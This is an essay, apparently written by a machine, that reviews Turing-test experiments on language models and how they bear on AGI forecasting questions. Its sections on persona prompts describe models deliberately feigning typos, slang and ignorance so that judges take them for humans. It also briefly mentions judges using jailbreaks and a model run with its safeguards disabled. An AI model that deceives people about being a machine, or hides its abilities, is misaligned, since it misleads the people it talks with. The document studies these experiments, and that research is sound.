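|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal, 2018 format (weak AGI question) | 25 minutes per judge, shared between one bot and one human | Four | Text | Fool at least half the judges | 69% per final |
| Strong AGI question | Two hours | Any number, with instructions to expose the machine | Text, images and audio | None given | Depends on the organisers |
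| Long, informed, adversarial test | At least two hours | Any number, all experts on how AI fails | Any that allow natural language | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the foils | 99.8% with ten judges and five foils |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two hours with each candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Text | Two of three judges say "human", and the median rank equals or beats that of two of the three foils | About 56% per trial |

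The test with the most lenient pass rule is probably the hardest. A machine that fools members of the public half the time might fool specialists only one time in twenty, and no plausible change to the pass rule would make that much difference. Comparing tests by their percentages alone is therefore risky.

### Who decides whether a system has passed?

The Loebner Prize no longer exists. It was last held in 2019, when its organiser, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour, made it part of a public event in Swansea. AISB (2019) reported that the chatbot exhibition had 17 systems and that the event drew more than 300 visitors. The contest had no human foils, and the people who talked to the bots knew they were bots.

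The weak AGI question can still resolve although the Loebner Prize contest has ended, because it asks for a test "of the type that would win" the silver medal. A similar test elsewhere might count, but someone would have to decide whether it was similar enough. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which depended on the medal itself, opened two years after the last contest, attracted five forecasters, and resolved as "Ambiguous" on 14 March 2025.

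A more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters. In December 2024 it was closed to new predictions and waiting for a resolution, and there seems to be no public record of one since then. The delay affects other forecasts, such as Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), which is about how long it will take from then for someone to develop an AGI. Nobody can start counting those years until it is settled when a system passed the silver test.

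Metaculus administrators also don't appear to have said publicly whether any existing study satisfies the Turing-test condition of the weak AGI question. The obvious candidate is the 2025 experiment in which judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, counted GPT-4.5 as having met the Loebner-style condition. By that count, the Atari game was the only condition still unmet.

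If each judge in a Loebner final picked GPT-4.5 with the same 73% probability, it would win the silver medal about 94% of the time, which many people would call reliable. But Loebner judges had 25 minutes rather than five, and a flaw that rarely shows up in a few messages may well show up in a few dozen. If the longer conversations lowered its chance with each judge to 40%, it would win silver only about half the time.

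The weak AGI question was still open in late October 2025, about seven months after the experiment's results came out. This doesn't show whether the administrators rejected the experiment, because the question stays open until all four of its conditions are met. Barnett's question was also open that month. It has no conditions besides the Turing test, but it requires a two-hour test, and the experiment's games lasted five minutes.

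Somebody also has to organise and pay for a suitable test. Traders on Manifold have asked when the tests will take place, and another trader replied that probably none are planned. One sold their shares partly because the market depends on someone running a test. Barnett's version, with four judges, five foils and separate two-hour interviews, would take a total of 48 hours from the judges and 40 from the foils, all of whom would have to be experts on how AI fails. Of the four tests, only the one in the bet has an organisation that seems committed to holding it, and it may not happen until 2029.

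The strong AGI question could resolve without the expense of a test, because it also accepts a statement by the developers or a vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Barnett's question resolves only when someone publishes a credible document showing that an AI passed, and Metaculus administrators will try to exclude tests that involved cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who broke the rules. They might well reject a test that a company ran on its own model, so someone with nothing to gain from a pass may have to pay for the test.

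## How often have language models been judged human?

In the most careful experiment so far, judges who talked to a language model and a person side by side picked the model as the human in 73% of games. The experiment belongs to a series that Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, began in 2023 with an easier test and a weaker model. Their judges, who were students or members of the public, had five minutes, or fifteen in one later study. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the two-hour tests in the Metaculus questions and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

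### Two-party tests, 2023 to 2025

The largest test by far was Human or Not, a game that the company AI21 Labs launched in 2023. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players guessed right in 73% of their chats with people and 60% of their chats with bots, which means they took a bot for a person 40% of the time.

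The 40% is hard to interpret. Players had 20 seconds to write each message and could use at most 100 characters, so a chat usually had four or five messages from each side. Many players pretended to be bots, which made real people harder to recognise. Some bots misspelled words on purpose, which seems to have helped them pass as human. In 26,000 chats where somebody commented on spelling, players identified the bot only 55% of the time. The game also had no obviously poor chatbot whose score would show how many players weren't paying attention.

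*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a two-party test with a five-minute limit, run on a public website. One of the candidates was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that plays a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user types and filling in stock replies. Across 4,730 games, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time and real people 66% of the time. They called OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, human in 49.7% of 855 games.

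GPT-4 did much worse with other prompts, scoring as low as 6% with one that was used in only 18 games. The best prompt told the model to be young and a bit sassy, to type mostly in lower case, to be bad at maths, and not to try very hard to convince anyone. Small changes could matter a lot. The best prompt was a light edit of one that scored 39%, and its own rate fell from 50% to 30% when the researchers turned down a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

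This was an exploratory study, and the judges and human foils were unpaid volunteers from social media. Some of the foils pretended to be machines. The best prompt also came from a trial of 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, so it needed a fresh test.

For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person took part in one round. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

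The paper counts this as a pass because GPT-4's rate was not significantly different from 50% while ELIZA's was well below it.

Despite the paper's title, judges could distinguish GPT-4 from a human slightly, because they called real people human significantly more often. If half the candidates had been people and half GPT-4, judges answering at the same rates would have been right about 56.5% of the time, the average of 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4. In a two-party test, how often judges call real people human is a better benchmark than 50%.

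The gap soon closed. The published version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication in which students called the newer GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people 71%. Other students then read transcripts of those conversations. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones) reports that these readers called the same GPT-4o persona human 84% of the time, but the figure was 30% when the prompt merely told GPT-4o to persuade the judge that it was human. The readers were right in 60% of all cases, against 64% for the judges who had asked the questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the questions apparently helped very little, perhaps because judges didn't know which ones to ask.

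### The three-party experiment

A three-party test removes the problem of generous judges and lets each judge compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. Other groups had already run three-party tests on older models, and their judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online participants from Prolific. They released the results as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in May 2026. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human candidate. The judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen and decide which was which. The researchers analysed 1,023 games with a median of eight messages, so a judge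 probably sent about four to each candidate.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In some games, each had a persona prompt with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In other games, each had only a basic prompt, with the information that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Both prompts included the rules and some recent news. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

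The table gives each system's win rate, meaning the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

| System | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
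| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

Llama's 56% is close to an even split because it averages two groups. Online participants picked Llama as the human clearly more often than they picked the real person, while students picked it slightly less often. The students were better judges against every system. Over all their games, they picked the real person 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the online participants.

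Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better than the online participants because they had more in common with the people they were questioning. A student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they did better with nearly every kind of question. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, in more than two games out of three. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model also passed in Finland, so common ground isn't a reliable defence there either.

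### Why a tie counts as a pass

A machine passes this kind of test when researchers fail to find that judges can tell it from the human participants. This is an awkward standard, because researchers can fail to find a difference even when one exists.

A small sample makes it harder to tell whether a machine's true win rate is below 50%. Suppose a machine wins 7 games out of 20. If the judges had all tossed coins, it would still have won seven or fewer about 13% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a tie. With the same win rate over 100 games, that chance falls to about 0.2%. If passing only requires a win rate that isn't significantly below 50%, an organiser could help a poor imitator pass by running fewer games. Something like this happened with the online participants, where GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won only 42% of its 76 games but was not significantly below 50%. Students caught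 it easily, and Jones and Bergen don't claim that it robustly passed.

Inattentive judges who click at random can also produce a tie, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. If everyone had been guessing, ELIZA would have tied with the human foils too, but its win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups.

ELIZA's score also puts a rough limit on how much guessing there was. Suppose the attentive judges always caught ELIZA and the rest guessed, picking it half the time. Its win rate of 23.3% would then mean that 46.6% of verdicts were guesses. If the same share of judges guessed in GPT-4.5's games, and attentive judges picked GPT-4.5 with probability q, then:

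0.466 × 0.5 + 0.534 × q = 0.728

This gives q ≈ 0.93, so even with that many careless judges, the careful ones would have preferred GPT-4.5 to the real person about nine times out of ten. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it can make a loss look like a tie but can't produce a win. A rate well above 50% is therefore much stronger evidence than a tie. GPT-4.5 reached such a rate in both groups, and Llama did so only among the online participants.

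The true amount of guessing was probably lower, because many judges who picked ELIZA had a reason. It seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. In the 2023 study, some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a current AI model.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so anyone who reversed their verdicts would have found the real person 73% of the time. This suggests its messages differed from people's in ways that judges noticed but misread. Strictly speaking, Llama came closer to being indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen argue that if two real people competed, one might also win more often because of their personality or way of writing. That seems right, but it means GPT-4.5 passed by being more convincing than most of the people it competed against rather than by being just like them.

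### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The prompt's effect bears on the claim that passing implies human-level AI. GPT-4.5 had the same underlying knowledge and reasoning ability with both prompts, yet it clearly failed among students with one and won with the other. The difference came from people's written advice on how to seem human. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* describes the persona as a way of pretending to be dumber, because the model had to make typos, skip punctuation and be bad at maths.

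Jones and Bergen still think the pass should count. All AI systems need some instructions, and people wrote ELIZA's rules too. Without a prompt, a language model would fail by admitting that it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to act human without being told. These are good reasons to say that GPT-4.5 together with its prompt passed, but weaker reasons to credit the model with knowing what makes someone seem human. The researchers had worked out much of that for it, choosing the persona after trying five prompts and seven models. Bergen accepts this distinction in UC San Diego's account of the study, saying that models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

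Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is less convincing, because a stylistic trick could be enough to beat some of those people. Nobody had coached the foils, and one who wrote careful, complete sentences might have looked more like a chatbot than a model that wrote "idk lol". Jones and Bergen wonder whether the foils would have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, which would be inexpensive to test.

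### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To find out whether judges needed more time, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and no option to stop early. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games. The median conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt.

Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed by the same standard as before, though GPT-5's lead over chance was only marginally significant.

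Among online participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Llama's overall rate in the five-minute games was also 56%, but that figure included students. Llama's drop could well be chance, though judges in the five-minute games were more accurate against Llama when a game lasted longer. Judges in the 15-minute study did no better in games with more messages. The OpenAI models can't be compared in the same way, because GPT-4.5 never played the longer game and GPT-5 never played the shorter one. Tripling the time didn't expose the models, but it may have made them slightly less convincing, and a two-hour interview would be eight times as long as the 15-minute game.

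### What judges asked and what gave machines away

Most judges in the five-minute games preferred small talk to Turing's sonnets and sums. Small talk came up in 61% of games, usually as questions about the candidate's day, job or other personal details. Judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50% of games, and asked directly whether the candidate was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

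Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

The newer results count against Kapor's expectation that a smart judge would expose a machine by asking about bodies, senses and feelings. In the 2024 study, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, one of the better rates. In the three-party games, which used newer models, such questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models have trained on a great deal of writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can probably imitate it easily.

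When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), though some just had a feeling. Judges were most often right when they cited how a candidate handled questions, such as always asking one back, or what a candidate didn't know. One judge wrote: "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Ignorance was a good sign that a candidate was human, so a machine does better if it hides some of its knowledge, as Kurzweil had predicted. The prompt in the 2024 study accordingly included an instruction not to know too much, especially about maths and languages.

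Knowing about AI gave judges no consistent advantage. In 2023, judges who reported some knowledge of language models did better than those who reported none, but Jones and Bergen didn't find this effect in 2024 or in the three-party studies. Judges rated their own knowledge, however, and someone who uses chatbots every day may still not know how they fail. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the specialists required by Barnett's informed test would do.

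### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. They argue that in 1950 machines differed from people most obviously in intellectual ability, so questions about chess or arithmetic would have exposed a machine. Computers have since become very good at such tasks, and judges now look for social and emotional differences instead.

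The judges' behaviour alone doesn't establish this. As the 2023 paper acknowledges, judges might ignore reasoning because they assume machines are already good at it, or because manner is easier to notice. ELIZA's score is stronger evidence, because if win rates followed intelligence closely, GPT-4o should have done far better than a program that matches patterns and fills in stock replies. GPT-4o did slightly worse.

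Ability still matters somewhat. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did better than Llama in both groups, and ELIZA couldn't have followed such a prompt. A low win rate may therefore be weak evidence about a system's intelligence, but to win often, a system must at least be able to keep up a character and respond sensibly to whatever the judge brings up. In 2024, Jones and Bergen thought the test unlikely to provide either necessary or sufficient evidence of intelligence, and said that at best it makes intelligence more probable.

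Judges can assess humanlikeness only against their own ideas of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 could beat real people by seeming more like the judges' idea of a person, and less like their idea of a machine, than the real people did. Those ideas can change quickly, and once people expect chatbots to use slang and make spelling mistakes, the same model with the same prompt may win fewer games.

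## Do the results hold in longer, stricter and different tests?

Other research groups have tested language models in different settings, with conflicting results. In two experiments with no time limit, judges in New Zealand identified the model in 36 of 37 games, while judges in Finland did no better than chance against a newer model. The experiments used different models, prompts and procedures, so we can't attribute the difference in results to time alone.

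### Games without a time limit

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions closely. They ran the three-party game in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury and let each judge continue until ready to decide. They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman to compare the machine's score with the man's, as Copeland thinks Turing intended. After exclusions, they had 37 games of each kind, and none of the 185 participants took part twice.

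The machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, failed badly by Turing's own comparison. Only one judge mistook it for the human, whereas judges failed to tell the man from the woman in 21 of 37 games (57%).

The men's score provides a pass mark, which Turing left open. A machine would have had to fool about 57% of these judges to pass, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50% with so few games. The 50% standard that other experiments use for convenience therefore looks about right. GPT-4.5's 73% in five-minute games is above both figures, though it came from different judges.

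Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models may have passed other tests because of short time limits, but their own data give this little support. Judges spent a median of 12 minutes on the machine game, and the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. Judges were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. This is a weak test of the effect of time, because judges made only one error in 37 machine games, which makes any effect hard to detect, and because judges who found a game easy could stop early.

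The model and its prompt seem a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, won only about a fifth of its games with a basic prompt in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. The Canterbury prompt told the model to pose as a student and make grammatical errors, but also to write "in formal language" and seldom ask a question back, whereas the persona that worked for GPT-4.5 used slang. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model can't do on its own, so unless the software added a delay, fast replies may have given it away. To isolate the effect of time, somebody would have to run the same model with the same prompt, with and without a time limit.

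Temtsin and colleagues also describe a smaller three-party experiment by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. They report that Restrepo Echavarría put the model's probability of passing at 0.98%. That figure is the chance (10/1,024) of exactly nine correct verdicts if every judge had tossed a coin, not the probability that the model would pass. It makes guessing an unlikely explanation for the judges' success. But a model that fools a third of judges on average could easily fool only one judge in a ten-game test.

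In the 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Based on the Canterbury timings, 15 minutes is as long as most ordinary judges would choose to take. About six in ten of the Canterbury machine games ended within 14 minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues estimate that 23 minutes would cover nine in ten. Two hours would make a difference mainly if judges want to keep probing or if the organisers require them to.

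### Stricter rules

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that most judges in these experiments never had a fair chance to identify the machine, and that too little time was only one reason. In Human or Not, for example, players had no fixed roles and little time, while the bots used backstories, slang and deliberate delays. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the game measured how well its designers had disguised the bots.

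Critics object to the five-minute three-party games for different reasons. Participants switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused them, and nobody paid them extra for being right. Judges also got worse over their eight rounds, although practice should have helped. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a win rate above 50% shows that something went wrong, because no machine can be more human than a human. That argument fails because judges can be wrong about what people are like.

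Rahimov and colleagues examined how much the rules matter by putting the same model through two tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In the simple test, a judge chatted for two minutes with one candidate, which was always the machine. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes to chat with a machine and a person side by side. The judge and the person each had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both earned a 50-cent bonus, equal to their basic pay, if the judge was right.

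Accuracy rose from 68% in the simple test to 93% in the enhanced one without a persona prompt, and from 44% to 71% with one. But the enhanced test changed the format, time, pay and screening together, so we can't tell which changes helped. The percentages also aren't fully comparable, because a judge who suspects everyone would score 100% in the simple test, where every candidate was a machine, but would gain nothing from that suspicion when forced to choose between two candidates.

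The bigger problem is the model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly 1/400 as many parameters as the Llama model in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Catching it is weak evidence of whether paid, attentive judges would catch a large one. Even so, the persona prompt still worked under the enhanced test's stricter rules, raising the model's win rate from 7% to 29%.

The complaints about short chats and single candidates don't apply to the 15-minute GPT-5 result. But GPT-5 had a persona prompt, so the complaint about researchers coaching the model still applies. More time also doesn't help a judge who doesn't much care about the answer.

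### A test in Finnish

The best reply to the complaint about coaching is the May 2026 Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context*. The researchers told the model about the experiment and asked it for a suitable prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. It recommended playing a Finnish student or worker who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details, avoids lists and doesn't understand everything too quickly. The researchers then gave that prompt to GPT-5.2, adding only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

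Thirty-six people completed the game in Finnish, each acting as judge and human foil at the same time. A judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from GPT-5.2, and said which was human. At the end, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. The researchers had predicted that judges would be able to tell the difference, because Finnish is much rarer than English in the text that models learn from, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language.

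A model supplied the advice here, which weakens Bergen's suggestion that models may be less able to work out for themselves what makes someone seem human. However, by 2026 the model could have picked up some of that advice from published accounts of earlier tests. The instruction about length also helped hide a difference that judges might otherwise have noticed.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, so the longest were close to the length of a two-hour test. But judges asked only about five questions each, because they also had to answer someone else's questions and wait for replies. In the five-minute English games, a judge sent each candidate about four messages, so the Finnish judges had far more time but hardly more evidence.

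The tie is also imprecise because there were so few games. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, the result is compatible with judges who are correct anywhere from about 35% to 68% of the time. GPT-5.2 met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but judges who were right in two games out of three could have produced the same outcome.

Language was the main thing that misled the judges. In 23 rounds they gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for thinking a candidate was human. They were right twice and wrong 15 times. One judge asked what advice the candidates would give their ten-year-old selves. One candidate recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, while the other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge chose the second as the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

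In older experiments of this kind, people tried to pass as members of social groups they didn't belong to, and language was the most reliable sign that they were pretending. Judges seem to have assumed that language would also expose the machine, but it writes colloquial Finnish well.

Shared experience may still help judges in a narrower community. The Finnish paper describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor expected machines to lack this sort of bodily knowledge. In the Finnish games, however, questions about physical surroundings and sensations gave judges no advantage, though judges relied on such evidence in only 14 of 178 rounds.

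### Speech

A machine that does well in writing can still be recognizable as a machine when it talks. This matters for the strong AGI question, whose test lets judges exchange audio with the candidates. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded studio conversations with them that usually lasted 20 to 60 seconds. By September 2025, 397 people had listened to recordings in an online game and made 2,968 judgments of whether a speaker was human.

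Listeners judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones. None of the nine systems came close to passing, even though the researchers had excluded conversations in which a system revealed what it was. They had also excluded many human conversations with interruptions, because the systems couldn't yet interrupt as people do.

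The systems scored near human level for coherence and for remembering what had been said. Their main problems were that their rhythm was too regular, they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and they agreed and apologised too readily. Scripts read out by speech-synthesis software fooled listeners more often than most of the conversational systems did, which suggests that the systems' manner, as well as their voices, made them less convincing.

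These listeners couldn't ask questions, so a live judge would probably have found the systems even easier to detect. But the result dates quickly, because it concerns systems from 2025 and depends on details of delivery that developers can work on directly.

### Friends and groups

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could pass as the paper's lead author among his own friends, a harder task than passing as just any human. The team gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro access to 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, along with a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography.

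In 20 rounds, the model competed against the man it was imitating, and judges correctly chose the man 13 times. In another ten, it competed against a friend of his who was also pretending to be him, and judges chose the model seven times. Neither result differs significantly from guessing. Judges would have had to identify the man in at least 15 of the 20 rounds for the result to be significant by the usual standard, so the experiment could have detected only a very poor imitation.

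It was also easier to pass than a Turing test because the judges didn't know that a machine was playing. When the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it. The judges also had to discuss topics such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and the rules excluded questions about shared memories, which would have been the obvious way to check. Some friends still noticed that the model overdid his habits, for example by using too many emojis or opening three messages with "Yo bruh".

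Group chats have been studied less. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into rooms of four for three-minute conversations. Afterwards everyone, including the models, judged who was human. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but four participants sharing three minutes had little time to question each other.

### Captions, colours and eye movements

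A typed conversation covers only some of what people do. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the Turing test to six tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In most tests, a judge saw one response or one finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

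The table gives the average rates from the 2025 preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*.

| Task | Human responses judged human | Machine responses judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 54% |
| Giving a word associated with another word | 58% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% |
| Naming the main colour in an image | 55% | 39% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 37% |
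| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% |

The gaps are small, but some of these tasks give judges very little to work with, since a single word reveals little about whoever chose it. Judges of eye movements were at chance even when the researchers had laid the same pattern over different images, so a machine's success on that task may show only that people can't read eye movements. A high score on all six tasks would therefore fall well short of showing that a system sees and describes the world as people do.

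The most capable systems also weren't the best at imitating people. The captioning model GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP's captions passed as human more often. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, imitated people in conversation slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5 did. When BlenderBot talked to another machine, judges called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people.

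Judges did far better when they could ask their own questions. In a live three-party version, they identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, even when the human foils tried to sound like machines. Some identifications were easy because the model's messages occasionally stated that it was an AI, and their timing and length differed from those of messages people typed on phones. Zhang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. The 28 judges made some mistakes over 188 trials, but they improved with more exchanges.

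In the recorded conversations, by contrast, extra length made only a modest difference. Extra time may help mainly when judges can use it to follow up a suspicion. If so, the recorded tests underestimate how much a two-hour interview would help. But the live trial with Llama was small, and its conversations ended after at most eight exchanges.

### Would better judges catch the machine?

A judge may fail because the machine's answers are just like a person's or because the judge misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a way to separate these possibilities. They showed each of 3,824 people a short story about an event such as a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two explanations of it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick out the human's explanation and others the machine's.

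People found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. On a standard measure of sensitivity, where zero means guessing, their score for picking the human fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. But a simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for GPT-4.

Many judges still treated long answers as a sign of a machine. That clue suited GPT-4, whose answers were noticeably longer than people's, but GPT-5 no longer wrote at such length. The judges gave too little weight to GPT-5's heavier punctuation and lack of typing errors. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it used the right clues and easily outperformed people.

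Performance also depends on whether people are asked to find the human or the machine. When they had to find the machine in a pair made up of a human and GPT-5, their sensitivity was 0.77, almost three times as high as when they had to find the human, even though finding one identifies the other. Judges in three-party tests are usually asked to find the human, so these tests may somewhat understate how well they can tell the two apart.

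All this suggests that more skilled judges could do better, and some direct evidence supports this. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer, though not the human's. In the speech test, listeners who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones.

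Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage of this kind in their live games, possibly because a persona prompt removes the clues that experienced users rely on. GPT-5 had no instruction to sound human when it wrote about the stories. With a persona prompt, it would presumably add typing errors and use less punctuation. The experts only read finished text and couldn't ask questions meant to trick the model, which is where their knowledge ought to help most.

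### How close have these tests come to the milestones?

The weak AGI question's Loebner-style test, which gives each judge 25 minutes, is the nearest. Models have already tied with people or beaten them in 15-minute three-party games. If each of four judges picked GPT-5 as the human with the same probability as in those games, it would win a silver medal about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a perfect imitator. Metaculus would decide whether that counts as "reliably".

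The other tests require conditions that none of these studies provided. The bet and both of the longer Metaculus tests require judges to question a model for two hours, but no judge did. The Finnish games came closest in length, but with about five questions each. Barnett's informed test requires a panel of AI experts to question a model live and experts to serve as human foils, and no study did either. The bet's rules also require judges to rank a machine against three people, which no judge did.

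The evidence on the strong AGI question is mixed. The nine speech systems failed in 2025, under easier conditions than a live interview. The image tasks covered captions and colours rather than a conversation in which a judge sends a photograph and asks about it. Nobody in these studies tested text, images and audio together.

The evidence on expertise is a good reason to expect models to win less often against specialists. But this hasn't been tested directly, and the evidence doesn't show how much less often they would win, or whether a model with a well-chosen persona would drop below the pass mark. The drop would have to be large for a model to fail Barnett's rule, which a machine can meet even if nearly half the judges identify it.

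## What could the systems that passed not do?

GPT-5 passed a 15-minute Turing test in which ordinary people were the judges, but it scored zero on storing new long-term memories and fails about half of the software tasks that take an expert a little over two hours. Most definitions of human-level AI seem to require at least one of these abilities, and under those definitions a system can pass this kind of Turing test without being human-level AI. Some researchers think those definitions are too strict and that language models already have human-level intelligence.

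### Did the same system pass and fall short?

The counterexample needs a single system that both passes and falls short. GPT-5 doesn't quite qualify, because the name covers several models. In the 15-minute games, Jones and Bergen used "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT, meaning it replies without first working through the problem at length. The shortfalls were found in other versions. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran GPT-5 as an agent with software tools. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* come from ChatGPT's "Auto" mode, which switches between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

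The mismatch probably doesn't matter. A model that can reason at length and use tools should do better at long tasks than the chat version alone, so if it falls short, the chat version presumably does too. This is an inference rather than a measurement, but it seems fairly safe.

The persona prompt also complicates the question, because the system that passed was a model together with its prompt. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) told the model not to show wide knowledge and to keep most answers under five words. Anything that obeyed those instructions would do terribly in an exam, but that wouldn't show that it lacked the ability to do better. It is fairer to judge the model by what it can do without the prompt. GPT-5 still falls short of human-level AI when judged this way.

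### Ten kinds of ability

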